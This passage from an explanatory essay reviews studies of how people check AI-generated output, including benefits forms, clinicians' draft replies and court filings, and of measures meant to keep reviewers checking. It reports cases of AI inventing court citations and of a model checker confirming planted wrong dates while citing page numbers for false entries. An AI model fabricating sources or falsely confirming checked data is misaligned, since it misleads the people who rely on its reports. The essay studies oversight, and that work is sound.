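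The paper presents this as better alignment and more standardised evaluations. The plainer reading is that reviewers submitted the AI's text almost unchanged. They may have read it closely and found it good, but the score would be just as high if they hadn't read it at all. The approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts has the same problem. The sample is also very small, at eleven applications.

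Another result suggests that reviewers working without the AI would sometimes have disagreed with it. On 764 past applications that people had assessed without AI, the model matched the reviewers' classification of a company's planned activities only about 70% of the time, and it tended to agree with the applicants more often than the reviewers did. If reviewers adopt the AI's classifications as readily as they adopted its summaries, much of that disagreement would disappear from the record, including cases where the reviewer would have been right.

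### AI drafts of replies to patients

Doctors and nurses who answer patients' messages have treated AI drafts very differently. In several American health systems, the software shows a draft reply beneath the patient's message, and the clinician can edit it or write a new one. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools, including several pilots with real patients.

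Clinicians did not use most of the drafts. They used 12% of about 21,000 drafts in one pilot and an average of 20% in another. In a third pilot, use was 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses. Only 2.6% of the drafts in that pilot were sent with little or no editing.

Use could be low even if most drafts were accurate. Doctors complained about tone and relevance as well as accuracy, and a doctor with a two-line answer in mind may not bother with a long draft. Some scepticism was justified, though, since about 7% of drafts in a simulated study of cancer care in the same review posed a risk of severe harm or death.

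The editing shows that clinicians were engaging with the text, but editing took time. In the pilot with 20% use, the time people spent reading messages and writing replies did not change. In another, which examined 10,679 replies, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. They kept the pleasantries from the drafts and rewrote the substance. Clinicians in the first of these two pilots still reported a lower task load and less exhaustion, so a draft can apparently make the work feel easier without making it faster.

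In July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth College presented a much larger study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, they compared AI drafts with the replies doctors had sent. The drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and failed to ask follow-up questions. For example, when a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea, the AI suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the doctor asked whether she might be pregnant.

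An omission like that is hard to find by proofreading because nothing in the draft looks wrong. To notice it, the doctor had to think about the patient separately from the draft. A caseworker checking a household size of four has a similar problem, with less practice at asking what is missing and less freedom to start from scratch.

The Dartmouth team estimated editing from the differences between texts and has yet to measure how much time doctors spend on it. The estimate may be too high, since two quite different replies can both be good, and a doctor who saw the AI's version might have sent it. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft helps substantially only when doctors change less than 30% of it. Adapting the models to how individual doctors write reduced the estimated editing by 26%. An office should be cautious about treating a similar fall as a success, because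 people edit less when drafts improve but also when they stop reading them. No one planted errors in the pilots or the Dartmouth study to tell the two apart.

### Invented citations in court filings

Court records contain some of the clearest examples of people approving AI text they hadn't checked. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, ChatGPT invented several court decisions when a lawyer used it for research. His colleague signed the filing without looking up the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. He had run his draft through ChatGPT and filed the result without reading it through.

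Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025. Many involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation, so not every case reflects a lawyer's carelessness.

The database also doesn't give a failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how often AI gave an invented citation to someone who was about to file, and how often that person missed it. The database covers only fabrications that reached a court, were noticed and were then written about by a judge. A rising count could mean that people are checking less, that more of them are using AI, or that judges and opposing lawyers have become better at spotting fakes.

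Courts could fill part of the gap with fairly little work by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings. That would show how many invented cases get through, including those nobody noticed. It wouldn't give a detection rate, because courts never see the fake cases that lawyers find and delete before filing.

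## Measures meant to make reviewers check, and their tests

The lawyers who filed invented cases could have caught them by looking each one up. Designers have tried to get people to do that kind of check by warning them, making them answer before they see the AI's suggestion, putting the evidence next to the suggestion, and giving them fewer things to check.

A fair test of these measures needs correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, because a measure that makes people suspicious will make them reject more of both. In the 2026 trial of a nudge for physicians, 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. The nudge had two parts, so a difference between the groups would not show which part caused it. A test should also record time, since an office could always catch more errors by paying for an extra hour per form.

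### Warnings and confidence marks

The simplest measure is a disclaimer telling people that the AI can make mistakes. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper on an interface for checking AI answers about research, summarises earlier experiments in which disclaimers that stayed on the screen could be effective. But a disclaimer applies to all 40 fields, so it doesn't show the caseworker which two are wrong.

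Confidence marks are meant to make reviewers check the AI's answers. In the experiments that *PaperTrail* summarises, marking the words a model was unsure of made people rely on it less and often slowed them down, but didn't reliably make them better at telling when to rely on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment comparing marks on individual words, on the relationships an answer described and on the answer as a whole. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marks on relationships led people to click fewer links and search the web less. Marks on whole answers made people less confident in their own final answers.

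*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking doubtful passages, warns that readers may assume the unmarked text has been verified. It also describes a limitation of methods that ask a model the same question several times and measure how much its answers vary. These methods find almost no uncertainty if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Software that never takes the hospital letter into account would answer "four" every time, so the household size would not be marked.

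Having the model state its doubt in words doesn't seem to help either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether seven models' justifications for their answers helped raters judge whether the answers were right. Larger and better-trained models answered more accurately, but their justifications were no more useful for spotting wrong answers, and sometimes less useful. Wording that matched a model's actual confidence made no real difference. Most of the raters were language models, though a smaller study with people supported the result.

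### Answering before seeing the suggestion

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by making people wait for the AI's suggestion or commit to their own answer before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient for 75% of the meals.

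| Condition | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion with a forcing function | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the ingredient right despite a wrong suggestion. But people subject to forcing did much worse than people who had no AI, so the wrong suggestions still caused errors.

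Overall scores were practically equal with and without forcing, which implies a loss somewhere else. The averages imply that people got about 72% of the ingredients right when a correct suggestion came with a plain explanation, and about 67% when it came with a forcing function. That gap is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing on every field would do more harm than good when the software is usually right. At an error rate of 5%, people would lose almost five points on the right suggestions and gain about one on the wrong ones.

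An office also can't rely on staff preferences to choose between designs. Participants who were keener to use a system frequently tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had planted errors. Before the final review, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

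The study provides weak support for adding a quiz to a form. According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but they did so compared with the what-if questions, and not clearly compared with no questions. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group gave accurate feedback less often than the group without questions.

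Answering questions about a plan also differs from doing the work. A caseworker who has to enter the household size before seeing the software's figure must open the family's papers and count.

#### Which opinion comes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's analysis before or after answering. They gave 70 American physicians an hour for up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis from the start. The other answered alone, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of it with their own answers, and could revise.

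Physicians scored 75% on their own, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's output first. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups that used the AI could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But the group that saw the AI's output first did nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. It also took slightly less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688, or with 723 once the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

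So answering first brought no gain here, but this was a poor test of whether it protects against bad advice. The AI was better than the physicians and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so deferring to it was usually right.

The trial does show that first answers are also useful for measurement. On diagnosis and next steps, physicians who had answered alone improved their score in 52 cases after seeing the AI's analysis and lowered it in 12. The researchers could identify those 12 cases only because they had a record of the physicians' first answers. A benefits office that recorded caseworkers' first entries on even a few fields could count the correct answers that caseworkers gave up because of a suggestion.

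The physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and these influenced the AI even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received them, compared with 3% where it had not. An office that copies this design should keep the caseworker's entry from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

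### Making the check cheaper

People may accept a suggestion because checking it isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this with mazes. An AI suggested which of four exits was the true one and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

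The highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people with the route accepted fewer wrong exits. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because following it was about as tiring as solving the maze. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

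An explanation therefore helps if reading it takes much less effort than doing the task and if it makes the mistake visible. For a form, a pay slip opened at the right line resembles the highlighted route, and a paragraph of reasoning resembles the written route. The mazes were a favourable case, though, because every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. If the software cites a lease that names four occupants, the evidence for a household of four looks good even if that number is wrong.

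#### Passages, explanations and highlights

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to form checking in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They had 162 members of the public check values that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article had five fields, such as the study's location and main finding, and about 30% of the values were wrong. Participants could open the whole article, three passages picked by a search algorithm, or a language model's explanation of the value.

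The paper reports how often people were right and how often they accepted a value. Combined with the 30% error rate, these figures show roughly how often people accepted wrong values and how often they accepted right ones.

| Supporting information | Wrong values caught | Right values rejected | Average time per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
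| Model's explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 seconds |

Overall accuracy was between 81% and 86% in all three groups, and the differences could be due to chance. A company that measured only accuracy and speed would have chosen the explanations, even though people who read them caught about half as many errors.

Participants in that group had some excuse, because the instructions told them that a different AI would check the value and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had asked the model to justify the value, and it mostly did so even when the value was wrong. Users of a product that generates a value and then a rationale for it are in much the same position.

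The passages saved 13 seconds per value without lowering detection of wrong values. But people also rejected more correct values, possibly because three paragraphs didn't always contain all the support. On a form this would mostly waste time, since a caseworker who doubts a correct income will usually open the pay slips before changing it. People tended to do best with the whole article when a value combined several facts. Monthly income and household size also combine several facts, so a caseworker needs access to the full documents as well as the passage.

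Highlighting can make reviewers miss more errors, depending on who chooses what to highlight. *HoT* (2025) describes a technique in which a model highlights the facts it relies on. In its test, 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions. With highlights, they took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62 and recognised 84% of the right answers instead of 79%, but they caught 55% of the wrong ones instead of 72%.

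Highlights still raise overall accuracy if few enough answers are wrong. They gain 5.7 points on right answers and lose 17.4 on wrong ones, so the break-even error rate is:

5.7 / (5.7 + 17.4) ≈ 25%

An office with good software would then see its staff become faster and more accurate while their detection rate fell. The rate would probably fall because the highlights follow the model's own reasoning. They draw attention to the documents the software used, which don't include the hospital letter. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the passages came from a separate search instead.

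#### Links that people don't open

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested source links with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, 22% of participants' answers were correct if it gave only a short answer, and 32% were correct if it also gave three links. When the AI was right, links raised the share from 67% to 73%. With links, participants took about 11 seconds longer when the AI was right and about 30 seconds longer when it was wrong.

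Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. Some of that gap may reflect the kind of person who clicks. Adding an explanation to the links lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong to 23%, about the same as with neither links nor an explanation.

These results support showing the source passage on the screen rather than behind a link, and leaving out the model's argument for its own answer. They don't show that sources make people reliable checkers, since even people who clicked on the sources were usually wrong when the AI was. However, the questions were deliberately hard, unlike a task such as looking up a birth date.

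In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court filings met each legal requirement for a ruling against someone who hadn't responded to a claim. An assistant that cited its sources raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points over 204 paired comparisons and cut review time by 24% to 34%. Reviewers didn't seem to miss more as a result. The comparison was with people who had no AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the citations or show how many of the assistant's mistakes reviewers caught.

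### Checking some fields and not others

If careful checking takes half a minute per value, an office can't expect staff to do it for every field of every form. Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, propose requiring it only for the kinds of field where the software is less accurate. They had language models fill in a 185-field record from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. The best model got 97% of dates and 93% of numbers right, but only 80% of free-text fields and 77% of categories, such as whether a finding was present. The researchers suggest that software check the dates and numbers against fixed rules and that a person check the rest.

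The proposal makes sense, but it would save little work on this record. Of the 185 fields, 157 were categories and 19 were free text, so the person would still have to verify 95% of them. It would save more work on a benefits form, which has more names, dates and amounts, but fixed rules would still miss some swapped dates.

Li and colleagues tested the models' output but not people reviewing it. A research assistant who filled in the records by hand was right 98.4% of the time, compared with 86% for the best model. To match the assistant's accuracy, a reviewer would have to fix nearly nine in ten of the model's errors without adding any. The model was small enough to run on a personal computer, and a leading model would presumably make fewer errors. Accuracy also varied between reports, falling below 65% on a few. A reviewer used to occasional mistakes might not realise that a third of a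 record was wrong.

Another way to choose fields is to have two models fill in the form and send a person the values on which the models disagree. *EviSearch* (2026) tried this on tables of clinical trial results. The cells selected for review made up 15.6% of all cells and contained 40% of the errors, and reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%. Reviewing the same number of randomly chosen cells would have raised it to 93.0%.

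Those gains appear to be calculated for a perfect reviewer. If someone checks 15.6% of cells at random and fixes every error there, accuracy rises by 15.6% of the 8.3 points of error, which gives the paper's 93.0%. A reviewer who fixed half of the errors in the selected cells would reach about 93.5%, still better than perfect checking of a random selection. Choosing the right fields may therefore matter as much as reviewing them well.

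Agreement between two systems doesn't prove that a value is right, because both may have overlooked the same letter. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a project on historical documents with 13,595 fields, where a final reviewer had to correct 7.2% and the rest were accepted because the systems agreed. People checked 60 of the accepted fields for hidden errors and found none.

Lijo recommends that any claim that a task needs no review be backed by about 3/q clean checks, where q is the highest error rate the office would tolerate. Sixty clean checks therefore rule out only error rates above roughly 5%. To skip review on surnames because fewer than 0.5% are wrong, a benefits office would need about 600 clean checks on surnames.

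### Leaving a field blank

Software that isn't sure of a value can leave the field empty. *FlowExtract* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026), a paper on digitising maintenance flowcharts, argues for this. Drawing on research into automation bias, it reasons that people notice a missing item more easily than a wrong one among plausible ones, so a reviewer should get a draft that is mostly right but incomplete, and add to it. The system found only 55% of the arrows between boxes, but 85% of the connections it proposed were correct. The study didn't test whether people completed the drafts properly.

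The results from *EviSearch* suggest a limit to the argument. When reviewers also checked the cells that both models had left empty, accuracy rose from 95.2% to 98.0%, which means that about a third of all errors were in those cells. But finding them meant checking nearly half of the table, because most of the empty cells were correctly empty. People notice a gap only where they expect a value, so a blank "monthly income" stands out, while a blank "other household members" looks as if no one else lives in the home.

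The form therefore has to distinguish fields that don't apply from fields the software couldn't fill, and block submission until someone deals with the unfilled ones. Otherwise many people will leave them blank, as most of AbdElazim and colleagues' participants preferred to do with a missing income.

Leaving a field blank also removes the help that a correct suggestion would have given, so it isn't always the cautious choice. In the experiment with caseworkers and a chatbot, suggestions on hard questions could help even if most were wrong, but on easy questions about four in five had to be right for suggestions to help. This suggests that the software should leave doubtful fields blank mainly where a person would get them right unaided. It could omit a doubtful household size, for example, because the caseworker can count the family. A doubtful answer about an obscure deduction may still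 be worth showing, ideally with the rule next to it.

### A second model as the checker

In an early test, a model did badly as a replacement for the human reviewer, even though it doesn't get bored. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check data that a person had extracted against the ten source documents. The researchers had added 39 errors, including wrong publication dates and entries swapped between documents. The model found two of them. It confirmed nine of the ten wrong dates, and for some of the other errors it cited page numbers where the false entry supposedly appeared.

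This happened in autumn 2024, with several documents in each request and a model that is now far out of date. Instructions also make a difference. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two open models, neither of them a leading one, found 12% of 145 known errors in research manuscripts when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when told to verify the content.

Other tests have gone better. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) describes a second model that received the document and the first model's values and could correct them. Its values were correct 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the first model's, and the gain was larger on difficult cases. The classifier that blocked 89% of dangerous commands is a more recent success, although judging a command is a different task from finding a mention of a baby in a hospital letter.

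Lijo's experiment from October 2026 suggests why model checkers miss errors. In 36 of the reviews, the draft contained a wrong figure. The model corrected it in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line in the source that exposed the error. In the other 16, it never looked at such a line. A model's lookups leave a record, so an office could require the model to open the source for every important field and then use the record to confirm that it did. The office has no comparable way to find out whether a caseworker read the pay slip or only had it on the screen.

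In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted the data first, GPT-4 compared their entries with the papers, and a person settled any disagreement. The person never starts from the AI's answer, which removes the main source of automation bias, but the office loses the time that automatic filling would save. This method could suit two or three important fields better than a whole form.

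In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who believed that a second AI had examined a value caught only 41% of the errors. A green tick from the checker might have the same effect, so it would be safer to show the caseworker only the disagreements, phrased as questions: "The hospital letter mentions a birth in March. Does the baby live with the family?"

### Planted errors in daily work

An office can't learn from these experiments how well its own staff check, but it could find out by planting errors in real forms. The software changes a value that is known to be right, records whether the caseworker notices, and restores the value after she presses submit. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues proposed tests of this kind, which they called "reliance drills", in a 2024 paper cited in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026).

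An office with 1,000 applications a month could plant an error in every fifth one. If staff caught half of the 200 planted errors, the office would know its overall detection rate to within about seven percentage points. But with 20 caseworkers, each would see only ten planted errors a month. Each person's rate would be uncertain by about 30 points either way, so a ranking of staff by those rates would mostly reflect chance.

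The planted errors have to resemble the software's own. Altered digits are easy to insert, but people in the emissions experiment caught far more of those than of the errors that broke a rule. An office that planted only altered digits would overestimate how many of the software's errors its reviewers catch.

Planted errors also affect the catch rate they are used to measure, because people find more errors when errors are more common. If the software makes two mistakes per form, adding one to every fifth form hardly matters. If it makes one mistake in every five forms, the same planting doubles the number of errors staff see and probably makes them more alert. That helps the families, but it makes the results a less reliable estimate of how many errors staff would catch without planting.

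The greatest danger is that a planted error reaches the county. The software must restore the correct value even if the connection fails or another caseworker takes over the file, so someone must establish that value beforehand. The software must also restore it before a parent signs, since nobody should have to declare under penalty of perjury that a deliberately false form is true. Staff should know that the programme exists, but not which forms it affects. Some may start rejecting correct values to be safe, so the office should count those rejections too.

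### Applying the measures to the 40-field form

With passages in front of them, people needed 33 seconds to check each value. At that rate, checking all 40 fields would take 22 minutes, and five minutes would be enough for nine.

In the earlier example with 30 easy fields and ten hard ones, the caseworker fixed 20% of the errors in the hard fields and made 1% of the correct values wrong across all fields. After she reviewed every field, an average of 1.86 errors remained per form.

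Suppose she now leaves the easy fields to rule-based checks and occasional audits. Even if the rules catch nothing, those fields will contain 0.30 errors, compared with 0.42 when she reviewed them, because she no longer spoils any right values. (If she spoiled only one in 1,000, reviewing them would leave 0.15, so the case for skipping them depends on how careful she is.)

She spends about five and a half minutes on the ten hard fields. Each value appears beside the passage it came from, with the full document one click away and no argument that the value is right. For household size and monthly income, she enters her own figure before seeing the software's, and the software produces its figure without access to hers. A second model reads every document in the file and flags conflicts with the form, which gives the hospital letter another chance to be noticed.

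If these measures together raised the share of hard errors the reviewer fixes from 20% to 50%, the form would go out with 1.23 errors instead of 1.86. The 50% is a guess, because nobody has tested this combination on a benefits form. An office could test it by planting 200 errors in the hard fields over a month, enough to tell a 50% detection rate from a 20% one.
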